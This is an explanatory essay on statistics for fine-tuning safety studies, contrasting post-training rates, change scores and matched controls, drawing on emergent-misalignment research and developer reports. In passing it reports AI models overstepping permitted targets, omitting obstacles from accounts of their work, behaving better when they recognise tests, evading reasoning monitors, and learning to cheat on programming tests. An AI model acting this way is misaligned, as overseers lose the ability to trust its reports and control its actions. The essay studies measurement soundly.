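# Absolute Rates or Changes from Baseline: Measuring What Fine-Tuning Did to a Model

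## Rates, changes and effects: what a fine-tuning study measures

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to give it a skill, a style or a field of knowledge that it lacks. It can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples. To look for such side effects, researchers give the model test prompts and count how often its answers are harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted. They can report the rate after training or the change from the rate before training. The two numbers can rank the same models in opposite orders, and neither necessarily measures what the training did, so people who write or rely on such studies need to work out which number supports which claim.

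### How a study runs

Every study needs a starting model, the exact checkpoint (saved set of weights) from which fine-tuning begins. It is usually an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to follow requests and to refuse harmful ones. Many papers call it "the base model", which can mislead because the same phrase is often used for a pretrained model that has learned only to predict text. The researchers train the starting model on their dataset, save the result as the fine-tuned model, and test it.

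In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, most of which contain wrong answers or bad advice in a single field, such as medicine, finance or car repair. Their test set has 3,202 prompts and covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each fine-tuned model, they removed the prompts on the subject of its training data, because a model that has learned to give bad medical advice will predictably do so when tested on medical prompts.

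A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. The team therefore collected ten answers to each prompt. This produced millions of answers, far too many for people to read, so two other language models each scored every answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for the behaviour in question. The team excluded answers with a coherence score of 50 or less and, for some behaviours such as deception, also excluded refusals. It counted the remaining answers with a behaviour score under 30 as misaligned, and the rate is their share of all remaining answers. The team used the same procedure and prompts for the starting model and the fine-tuned model.

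Emergent misalignment, the phenomenon studied here and the source of most examples in this field, is broad misbehaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting model gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the team rewrote the dataset to give the requests a harmless motive, such as a computer security class. *Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a particular set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

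When the starting rate is zero, the rate after training equals the change, so it doesn't matter which one is reported. In some later studies the starting rate was not zero, so the two numbers differ. On the deception prompts of Domingues and colleagues, for example, the eight models had rates between 40% and 70% before any fine-tuning.

### Level, change score and effect

The starting model has a rate r₀ on some test, and the fine-tuned model has a rate r₁ on the same test. The level is r₁, and the change score is r₁ − r₀. The effect of training is r₁ − rₐ, where rₐ is the rate the same starting model would have shown if the researchers had done something else with it. A study has to specify that alternative, which may be no fine-tuning at all, training on the same number of harmless examples, or training on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones.

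Once researchers have trained a model on insecure code, they cannot observe how it would have behaved after training on secure code instead, so they have to estimate rₐ from another model. If the alternative is "no fine-tuning", they can measure rₐ on the starting model, because a model's weights do not change without training. The change score then equals the effect, apart from noise in the sampling and scoring. (Drug trials lack this advantage, since patients can recover or get worse without treatment.) But this equality depends on the choice of alternative. The usual claim about emergent misalignment concerns the content of the training data, so the relevant alternative is training on other content.

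Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give figures from which a reader can compute both quantities. They fine-tuned GPT-4o once on insecure code and once on secure code, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The starting model scored 75.5%, the insecure-code model 63.5% and the secure-code model 83.0%. The change score for insecure code is a fall of 12 points. The gap between the two fine-tuned models is 19.5 points, because training on secure code raised the score. Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment by this gap, with the secure-code model as a matched control, i.e. a second fine-tune of the same starting model that differs only in the ingredient under study. (The choice of comparison model has difficulties of its own.)

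Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment scores at the start lost more during insecure-code training (r = −0.60), but the starting score did not predict the gap between insecure and secure training (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). They suggest that well-aligned models may lose more from any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount, rather than being especially vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

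An absolute rate alone supports a descriptive claim. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) define this roughly as a claim that a behaviour occurs at a certain rate in a given setting and with a given evaluator. When a paper names a cause, such as a training signal, they ask for an intervention and for tests of other explanations. Sometimes the control rate is so low that the absolute rate is almost as informative as the difference from the control. In conference slides, Betley and colleagues report that, when prompts addressed it as an assistant, a pretrained model gave 58.2% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code and 2.6% after fine-tuning on secure code. The difference, about 56 percentage points, is close to the insecure-code rate.

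The choice between reporting an absolute rate and a change from baseline matters a good deal when rates are low. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, separately on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of scatological material. Their judge still classed 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. A paper that reported only a 6% rate after training on harmful data would therefore not have shown that the harmful content had any effect.

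### Two models with different starting rates

Suppose fine-tuning raises model A's rate on a test of misbehaviour from 2% to 12%, and model B's from 30% to 32%. Model B is now worse, but model A changed more, by 10 percentage points against 2. It is less clear which training was more harmful.

The four rates are not enough to determine that. The table shows the effect under two assumptions about how harmless training of the same length would have changed each model.

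| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 2% | 30% |
| Rate after training (level) | 12% | 32% |
| Change score | +10 points | +2 points |
| Effect, if harmless training would have moved neither model | +10 points | +2 points |
| Effect, if harmless training would have left A at 11% and B at 20% | +1 point | +12 points |

Harmless training can lower a rate, as it does for B in the last row. In the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, deception fell on average in the matched controls. Even when the control rates are known, researchers have to decide whether a one-point increase from 2% matters as much as one from 30%. Comparing groups with different starting averages also raises a problem that statisticians call Lord's paradox.

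Models A and B are invented, but published results contain the same reversal. In Domingues and colleagues' data, Gemma-4-31B's deception rate starts at 70.3% and rises by an average of 12.3 points across the thirteen datasets. Gemma-3-12B's rate starts at 40.1% and rises by an average of 35.3 points. Adding the average rise to the starting rate gives roughly 83% and 75%, so the model with the higher final rate rose about a third as much.

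### What counts as one observation

Each of these numbers has some uncertainty, and how much depends on the unit of analysis, which is whatever the study treats as one independent observation. In a fine-tuning study, the unit may be a single sampled answer, a prompt, a training run or a model.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates for three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data respectively. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times, for 1,344 answers per model. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time and the financial model's 34.5%. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the medical rate (the typical size of its chance error) would be 1.2 points, and the two rates would differ by more than four standard errors of the difference. But answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If all eight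 always agreed, the study would have only 168 independent observations per model. The standard error of the medical rate would then be 3.4 points, and the gap between the two models would be about one and a half standard errors of the difference. The actual standard errors lie somewhere between these extremes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts of a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

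(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between prompts in their true rates, and W is the average variance among answers to one prompt. Further answers to the same prompts shrink only the W/K term. Once that term is small, only new prompts help. A standard remedy for error bars that are too narrow is to resample whole prompts with everything that belongs to them, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

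If two models answer the same prompts, a researcher can also pair their scores, subtracting them prompt by prompt and computing the standard error of the differences. Prompts on which the models score alike then contribute little noise. In Miller's formulas, pairing reduces the variance of the mean difference by twice the covariance of the two models' scores, divided by n. If the scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also averages repeated predictions, which in controlled experiments can reveal differences several times smaller.

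None of this covers the randomness of training itself. Two runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, produce different models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained nearly all of their open models with two seeds. The secure-code version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had the better alignment score by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale with one seed, and the worse score by 0.37 points with the other. Of the twelve open models, two showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds and three with only one. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed throughout, and they acknowledge that their intervals, which come from resampling prompts, leave out the variation between runs. Such intervals are suitable for a claim about one fine-tuned model, but a claim about what a dataset or method does covers every model that the same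 recipe might have produced, so its unit of analysis is the training run.

Jose and Stastny (2026) carried out an analysis of this kind in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to cheat on programming tests. They first trained some of the copies on synthetic documents that present such cheating as acceptable. The four runs with documents ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into a group of four and a group of five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, as the paper reports. More answers from the same nine models would not have lowered it.

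This is still a comparison of levels, and the model with the document training already had a higher misalignment score before the reinforcement learning began, mainly because of one evaluation. Without that evaluation, Jose and Stastny obtained p = 0.016, so the initial difference probably does not explain the whole gap.

These nine runs are unpaired data when used to test whether two recipes differ, because no run with documents corresponds to a particular run without them. If the question is whether two particular models differ, their answers to each prompt form a pair. Researchers can also pair runs by design, as Domingues and colleagues did by giving each harmful fine-tune a control with the same starting model and settings.

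A claim about language models in general should count each model as one data point. Schreiber and Goldstein collected more than a million answers, but their finding that larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment (r = 0.67) rests on only 13 data points, each the difference between one model's secure-code and insecure-code versions. They warn that two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, may be responsible for the correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between susceptibility and size among their eight models.

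## The rate after training: what it can and cannot show

Anyone deciding whether a fine-tuned model is fit for use needs to know how often it misbehaves after training, because that is the rate users will encounter. A customer who gets dangerous advice from the model is no better off if it already gave such advice before fine-tuning. Someone choosing between the fine-tuned model and the starting model needs the rates for both, and can calculate the change from them. The change alone is not enough, because a model whose rate rose by 10 points may now misbehave 10% of the time or 90%.

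Estimates of harm also use the rate after training. If a model misbehaves at rate r in some kind of conversation, N such conversations take place, and a bad answer does harm h on average, the expected harm is r × N × h. The starting rate is not part of this calculation. But r is the rate in actual use, whereas a study measures the rate on its test prompts. One of the starting models of Domingues and colleagues had a rate of about 70% on the deception prompts, which is a poor guide to how often it deceives people in ordinary conversations, because the test concentrates on situations that invite deception. N and h can also change, since people give a more capable model more work and more access to their systems, and the same rate may then lead to more harm.

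The third reason for reporting levels is that safety limits are usually absolute. A hospital might accept at most one harmful answer in a thousand, whatever the rate was before training. If the limit applied only to the change, a model whose rate fell from 41% to 40% would pass. A developer could also add half a percentage point in each of twenty rounds of training and end 10 points higher without breaking the limit.

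### Two small changes at very different levels

Two invented models show how far these reasons go. Fine-tuning triples model C's low rate of misbehaviour and reduces model D's high one.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 0.1% | 30% |
| Rate after training (level) | 0.3% | 25% |
| Change score | +0.2 points | −5 points |
| Bad answers per million, before | 1,000 | 300,000 |
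| Bad answers per million, after | 3,000 | 250,000 |
| Within a limit of 1%? | Before and after | Neither before nor after |

A buyer should prefer C, since D still gives about 83 times as many bad answers, though a ranking by change score would put D first. But the rates after training do not show that D's training may have done some good and C's some harm. C's developer would want to know that C's rate had tripled before using more of the same data, even though the model is well within the limit. If the limit were 0.2%, the training would have pushed C over it.

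Detecting C's change also takes many more answers than checking its level against the 1% limit. In 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, the developer should expect one bad answer before training and three after, a difference that chance could easily produce. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 7,800 independent answers from each checkpoint. (D's fall would take about 1,250.) But three bad answers in 1,000 put the upper end of a 95% confidence interval just under 0.9%, so the developer could reasonably say that C meets the limit on this test without knowing whether training made it worse.

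### What developers and evaluators report

Developers often compare a new release with the previous one. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they were more likely to omit a known obstacle, such as a missing file, from their account of what they had done.

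The announcement of the previous release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a more dramatic comparison. OpenAI tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to overstep on tasks like these, but it does not identify the cause. OpenAI credits the new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not simply the checkpoint from which a fine-tuning run began. Any of the changes between the two models could be responsible for the 48-point difference.

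A model with a measured rate of 0% may still misbehave occasionally. If a model does something in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n. A model with no violations in 100 trials could therefore still have a true rate of 3%, and lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a violation. This uncertainty matters most for acts that are rare but do great harm.

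A comparison with a predecessor also doesn't show whether either model is good enough. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the new models' system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), Mowshowitz (2026) objects to taking comfort from similar scores. Mowshowitz already considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" and expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. On this view, a model that does no better than its predecessor is falling behind.

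OpenAI's own findings offer some support for this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of bad behaviour will be lower than its rate in use, and a comparison with a less aware predecessor will make it look better than it should. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported fewer violations of security and safety restrictions than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also reported that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. A fall in r might therefore come with a rise in h, since people are slower to stop a violation they cannot see.

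OpenAI also applies absolute thresholds, which a model meets or misses regardless of its predecessor's score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, both new models meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, but only Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These thresholds apply to what a model is able to do, however, not to how often it tends to misbehave.

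To judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, an evaluator has to combine the two. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several of the remaining kinds. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so a comparison with predecessors can be evidence for an absolute claim if the new models resemble them in the relevant ways. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

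METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, examined that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its conclusion bears on whether these models were safe to use in the summer of 2026. It is not evidence that Anthropic's alignment training worked, because a badly aligned model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe also poses a low risk of one.

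Absolute judgements can also appear to conflict with each other. METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the early warning threshold for automated AI research had been reached. Both judgements can be true because an early warning threshold is only useful if it comes before the danger, so "low risk" does not imply "below the threshold".

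An absolute rating can also hide a trend. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" in its first risk report to "low" in its second. The "low" rating may be enough for a decision about present use, but someone planning for the next few models would also want to know about the change.

### When a level can stand in for a change

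The level exceeds the change score by the starting rate. If a model goes from 0.5% to 20%, treating the level as the change overstates the change by half a percentage point, which seldom matters. If it goes from 2% to 3%, the level is three times the change. The level is therefore a good approximation of the change only when the starting rate is small compared with the level.

Researchers also have to measure the starting rate on the same test they use after training, with the same judge and settings. A low starting rate on other prompts doesn't show that the rate was low on that test. For example, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the eight models Domingues and colleagues studied, had an overall starting rate of 13.5%, but its starting rate on the deception prompts was far higher.

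The best-known result on emergent misalignment passes this test, because GPT-4o started from 0% on the selected questions. The result is less clear for the other models in that work. In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the *Nature* paper, a referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of around 3% or less on the preregistered prompts, which the researchers had committed to in advance. If such a model had a rate of 1% before training, that would account for a third or more of its rate afterward. The same referee thought the set of questions, 8 main ones and 48 others, was too small.

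There is one comparison for which the starting rate does not matter, however high it is. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one starting model on datasets X and Y and tests both results on the same prompts. The difference between the change scores is

(r_X − r₀) − (r_Y − r₀) = r_X − r_Y

which is the difference between the levels. The two measures must therefore rank the datasets in the same order. This is still true if the researcher averages over several starting models, as long as every dataset is tried on all of them. Levels and change scores can only disagree about the order when the starting rates differ between the things being ranked, as they do when a study ranks models.

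### EMERGE: eight behaviours, thirteen datasets, eight models

Most papers on emergent misalignment still report only the share of misaligned answers after training, using either the eight main questions of Betley and colleagues or a longer list of 56. Domingues and colleagues thought this was the wrong quantity, so they built a benchmark called EMERGE, dated November 2026. They define emergent misalignment as an increase caused by fine-tuning, and point out that a safety benchmark applied only to the finished model would mix that increase with any misalignment already present before fine-tuning.

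EMERGE's 3,202 prompts come from established benchmarks, with roughly 400 for each behaviour. The eight behaviours are deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), sycophancy, abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each has its own scoring guide. For the first four, the judges compare each answer with a reference answer or an established fact, and they exclude refusals because these leave nothing to compare. For the other four, a refusal is a good outcome, so the judges include it.

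The team produced 104 fine-tuned models, with one training run for each combination of model and dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and went through each dataset once. They chose datasets with at least 4,000 examples and, where a dataset had overt and subtle versions, used the overt one. Twelve of the thirteen datasets have a matched control with good answers to the same prompts.

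To remove test prompts on the same subject as the training data, the team had GPT-5 sort all the prompts into 15 subjects, then checked the labels by hand. If fewer than 100 prompts remained for a behaviour, they dropped that behaviour for that dataset. They also excluded sycophancy for models trained to be sycophantic, and hallucination for models trained to hallucinate, because the training was meant to increase those behaviours. Separate tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following show whether a model has become less competent. A loss of competence can look like misalignment when the judge is checking facts.

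The team calculates the shift in each behaviour by dividing the rise in its rate by the largest rise possible from the starting rate. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model reached the worst possible rate. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shifts range from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost 6.67 points on the competence tests, so part of its shift may not be misalignment.

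The Qwen model's misalignment rate was 13.5% before training and 13.7% after. A reader who saw only the second figure could easily blame the thirteen harmful datasets for misalignment that was mostly there already. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have had less effect on this model because its unusual architecture meant that the added weights reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The small shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model would change as little under other kinds of training. Someone who deployed one of these fine-tuned versions would still face the 13.7% rate.

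### Does the usual single rate agree with the shifts?

Domingues and colleagues also put the eight standard questions to all 104 fine-tuned models, using the same judges and the same threshold for misalignment. They then compared each model's rate of misaligned answers with its average shift on EMERGE. The rank correlation was 0.84 with the eight questions and 0.90 with the list of 56, where 1 means that the two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The single rate is therefore a decent guide to how much a model's behaviour changed overall.

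The rate after training is a much poorer guide to which behaviour changed. In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models, both models had identical rates on the eight questions. The median pair still differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where the two models were furthest apart, about four times the difference that resampling the prompts would produce for a single model. The rates explained 79% of the variance in the shifts for anti-human sentiment but only 28% for deception.

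Averaged over the eight models, the two measures also ordered 21% of dataset pairs (about 16 of 78) in opposite ways. Models trained on incorrect financial advice scored 0.18 on the standard questions, slightly more than those trained on sycophancy (0.17) and well above those trained on hallucination (0.08), but the average shifts for sycophancy and hallucination were more than twice as large as the one for finance. Models trained on insecure code, the dataset that made the phenomenon famous, scored 0.00 on the standard questions but shifted by 0.18 in discrimination. Those trained on wrong mathematics also scored 0.00 but shifted by 0.31 in deception.

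The team did not test the starting models on the standard questions, as they acknowledge, so these reversals come from comparing a level on one set of questions with a shift on another. The reversals alone are therefore not a case against levels, because the difference in questions may also contribute to them. The published figures allow a reader to separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the questions, at least in part.

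The missing starting rates don't affect the order of the datasets. Every dataset used the same eight models, so subtracting the models' average starting rate on the standard questions would lower all thirteen scores by the same amount. The 21% must come from other differences: the questions, the separate scoring guides, the removal of prompts on the training subject, and the division by how far each model's rate could still rise, which gives more weight to a rise in a model that started high.

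The case of insecure code is even clearer. The model scored zero on the eight standard questions after training, and a rate cannot be negative, so the change from baseline on those questions could only have been zero or a fall. The shift in discrimination shows up because EMERGE has prompts about discrimination. A researcher who used only the eight questions would have missed it, whether they measured the absolute rate or the change.

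The correlation of 0.84 is harder to interpret because it covers all 104 combinations of model and dataset, and the models may have had different starting rates on the standard questions. Subtracting the starting rates would hardly change the correlation if all eight were close to zero, as GPT-4o's was, but could raise or lower it if some were not. Measuring them would require testing the eight original models on the eight questions, a small addition to the 104 fine-tuned models already tested.

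## The change from baseline, and which baseline to use

A model's rate of misbehaviour after fine-tuning includes any misbehaviour it showed before. Subtracting the starting rate removes that part. It also removes much of the effect of the particular test used. If some prompts draw bad answers from every model, they raise both rates, so most of their effect cancels. The change score is therefore a sound measure of what one training run did to one model.

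People usually want to go further and say that the flaws in the training data caused the change. This requires assuming that training on sound data would have left the rate unchanged, and they can't check that assumption from the starting rate.

Let r_c be the rate after the same amount of training on harmless data. Then

r₁ − r₀ = (r₁ − r_c) + (r_c − r₀)

Here r₁ − r_c is the effect of the flawed content, and r_c − r₀ is benign drift, the change in the rate that harmless fine-tuning produces by itself. The change score equals the effect of the content only if the drift is zero. It overstates the effect if harmless training would have raised the rate, as in the last row of the earlier table for model A, and understates it if harmless training would have lowered the rate, as for model B.

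### Four baselines and the claims they support

Studies of language models use at least four baselines, so readers can't tell from the word "baseline" alone which one a study used.

| Baseline | What separates it from the model under test | Claim that the difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | All training after pretraining | The later training as a whole raised or lowered the rate |
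| Starting model | One fine-tuning run | This run moved the rate by this much |
| Matched control | One ingredient of the run, such as the quality of the answers | This ingredient moved the rate by this much |
| Previous release | Anything the developer changed | The new product misbehaves more or less often than the old one |

The right baseline depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on patient letters. To find out whether the run weakened the model's refusals, the hospital should compare it with the starting model. Weaker refusals are a problem even if any other set of letters would have had the same effect. But before the hospital pays someone to clean up the letters, it should use a matched control to find out whether their content was responsible.

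Comparing a model with the previous release, such as GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, is useful to a customer choosing between the two, but it is a poor way to identify what caused any differences.

### Why a pretrained model and its instruct version are not enough

Developers of open-weight models often publish both a pretrained model and the instruction-tuned version made from it, so anyone can test both and calculate the difference in their results. But the training between them may include several stages, such as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, and the difference measures only their combined effect.

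Suppose a pretrained model flatters users in 30% of its answers, supervised fine-tuning lowers this to 10%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 25%. Supervised fine-tuning helped a great deal, and reinforcement learning undid three quarters of the improvement. Someone who compares only the first and last models sees a fall of 5 points and can't tell this history from a small improvement at every stage, so they may conclude that the later training helped slightly. The test format may also contribute to the measured difference, because a pretrained model continues a text and may not treat a question as something to answer.

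Knowing which training stage changed a behaviour does not show what changed inside the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that the same fall in a behaviour could mean that training removed the mechanism behind it, built a competing one, or made the model use the old one less. They tracked sycophancy and repetitive text across checkpoints of controlled training runs. Supervised fine-tuning substantially altered the patterns of internal activity that went with each behaviour. Reward-based training mostly kept those patterns and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. Two stages could therefore reduce sycophancy equally but change the model's internals in different ways.

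With a checkpoint from the end of every stage, researchers can divide the total change into one change per stage. This is much more informative than having only the first and last checkpoints, but each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so its contribution might differ if the stages were in another order. To find the effect of a stage, a developer has to train the model with and without it.

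### Harmless data also moves a model

Gupta and colleagues used two odd but harmless datasets that follow earlier experiments by Woodruff and by Bostock. One has 5,000 exchanges that express unpopular tastes in areas such as art, music and architecture. The other has 200 question-and-answer pairs, with correct and practical answers on subjects such as manure and medical stool samples. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset for three epochs (passes through the data) and sampled 150 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

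That makes 1,200 answers per model. The model trained on the taste dataset gave 918 coherent answers, and the judge classed 54 of these (5.88%) as misaligned. The model trained on the other dataset gave 1,039 coherent answers, and the judge classed 47 (4.52%) as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues reported after training on deliberately flawed code. The rates come from separate experiments, so they don't show that the flaws in the code had no effect.

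These are also levels, and Gupta and colleagues give no rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training. Most of the 5.88% would be drift if the model had started at 1%, but hardly any would be if it had started at 5%. The experiment shows what rate a researcher might find after harmless training, which is the number to compare with a rate after harmful training, but it doesn't show how far the harmless training moved the model.

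Nearly a quarter of the answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes were incoherent, so some of the misaligned ones may reflect a loss of competence. Gupta and colleagues list this and a general erosion of safety training as possible explanations, and say they cannot separate them with their results.

Some answers that a judge marks as misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning hardly count as misalignment. A model trained to turn questions into database queries may reply to a worried user with a query, and one trained on fiction may answer a question about diving safety with a rambling story. Both are using a trained style in the wrong setting. A small model may also give dangerous advice about an electrical socket simply because it lacks the knowledge to do better. A study of emergent misalignment, which is supposed to be a broad change of character, has good reason to leave such answers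 out, and the definition that Domingues and colleagues adopt excludes misbehaviour that comes from lost capability. For a company about to deploy the model, bad advice about sockets counts whatever its cause. In either case, the same rule has to apply to the baseline and the fine-tuned model. If the judge gets a description of the training data to help it recognise a carried-over style, it needs the same description when it scores the baseline.

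Ordinary data can have an effect too. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a widely used public collection, after checking that the conversations passed content moderation. The model's misalignment score rose by 0.13 on Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour in long conversations. Training on only half of the conversations raised it by 0.21. Some of that gap may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat "harmless data" as a single baseline with a fixed amount of drift.

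For their multiple-choice tests, Chen and colleagues also use a measure that counts any fall in a behaviour as zero and then averages over fifteen behaviours. This stops an improvement in one behaviour from hiding harm in another, but random movement means that even a model with no real change would usually score above zero. For example, if one behaviour goes up by 2 points and another goes down by 2, their plain average is zero, but this measure gives 1. A reader should therefore compare the score with that of a harmless run.

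### How often public fine-tunes change

The experiments above use datasets that researchers picked. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it, that other people had published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their training tasks were not necessarily related to safety. The team ran each one, and the two original models, on 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks in 13 categories. A judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the team subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's average in each category. They labelled a change of less than 0.08 in either direction "largely unchanged", a change of 0.60 or more "substantially" safer or riskier, and anything in between "slightly"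 safer or riskier.

The main aim was to train models to describe their own changes, but one of the simple comparisons also shows roughly how common the changes were. Across nine categories, a predictor that always gave the most frequent label in the training set was right for 65% of the results from held-out Qwen fine-tunes and 54% of those from held-out Gemma fine-tunes. Its accuracy was the same whether or not the labels separated slight changes from substantial ones, so the label was almost certainly "largely unchanged". If so, between a third and a half of the results changed by at least 0.08. Some pairs of fine-tunes changed in opposite directions in the same category, with one becoming safer and the other riskier.

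Some of these changes are probably noise. The violence category has 327 prompts, so one answer that goes from the best score to the worst moves its average by about 0.01. The political persuasion category has only 20 prompts, so the same change moves its average by 0.2, more than twice the cut-off. For the same fine-tunes, the predictor was right less often in the four categories that the team had kept out of training, at 48% for Qwen and 51% for Gemma. Three of those categories have 35 prompts or fewer. This is expected if a fixed cut-off lets through more noise in small categories, though fine-tuning may also affect those subjects more.

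Many public fine-tunes differ measurably from the model they started from. But the 213 models have no matched controls, so nobody can tell which part of their training caused the differences.

### What EMERGE's matched controls show

Domingues and colleagues also trained all eight models on EMERGE's controls, all but one of which contain good answers to the prompts used in the flawed data. This gave them 104 control models to compare with the 104 trained on flawed data.

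The table gives the average shift for five of the eight behaviours and overall. As before, shifts are shares of the largest possible rise, not percentage points.

| Behaviour | Flawed answers | Good answers (control) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | +0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | +0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hallucination | +0.254 | +0.029 | 0.225 |
| Sycophancy | +0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
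| Help with weapons of mass destruction | +0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Average over behaviours | +0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

For most behaviours the controls hardly moved, so the change from the starting model is a good estimate of the effect of the flawed answers. Deception is the clear exception. For a model that starts at 54%, roughly the average on those prompts, the shifts amount to a rise of about 20 percentage points after flawed answers and a fall of about 5 after good ones. The effect of the flawed answers is therefore about 25 points, and the change from the starting model understates it by a fifth. For weapons it understates the effect by a third, although both the change and the effect are small. For hallucination it overstates the effect, because the controls also got slightly worse.

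Both 0.543 and 0.429 are valid measures of the damage. The larger figure compares training on bad answers with training on good ones, and the good ones appear to have made the models more honest. It is the right figure for estimating what would have happened with a better version of the dataset, while 0.429 measures how much more deceptive the model became. A third kind of run, on harmless data unrelated to the flawed dataset, would help to show how much of the fall in deception came from good answers to these particular prompts and how much from fine-tuning in general.

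Many of EMERGE's prompts invite misbehaviour, so a high score might reflect the prompt more than any change in the model. Subtracting the starting rate partly addresses this objection, because the starting model faced the same prompts. But it doesn't rule out the possibility that any fine-tuning at all makes a model easier to push into misbehaving. The controls also help here, because if that were so, the control models would have misbehaved too, and on the whole they did not.

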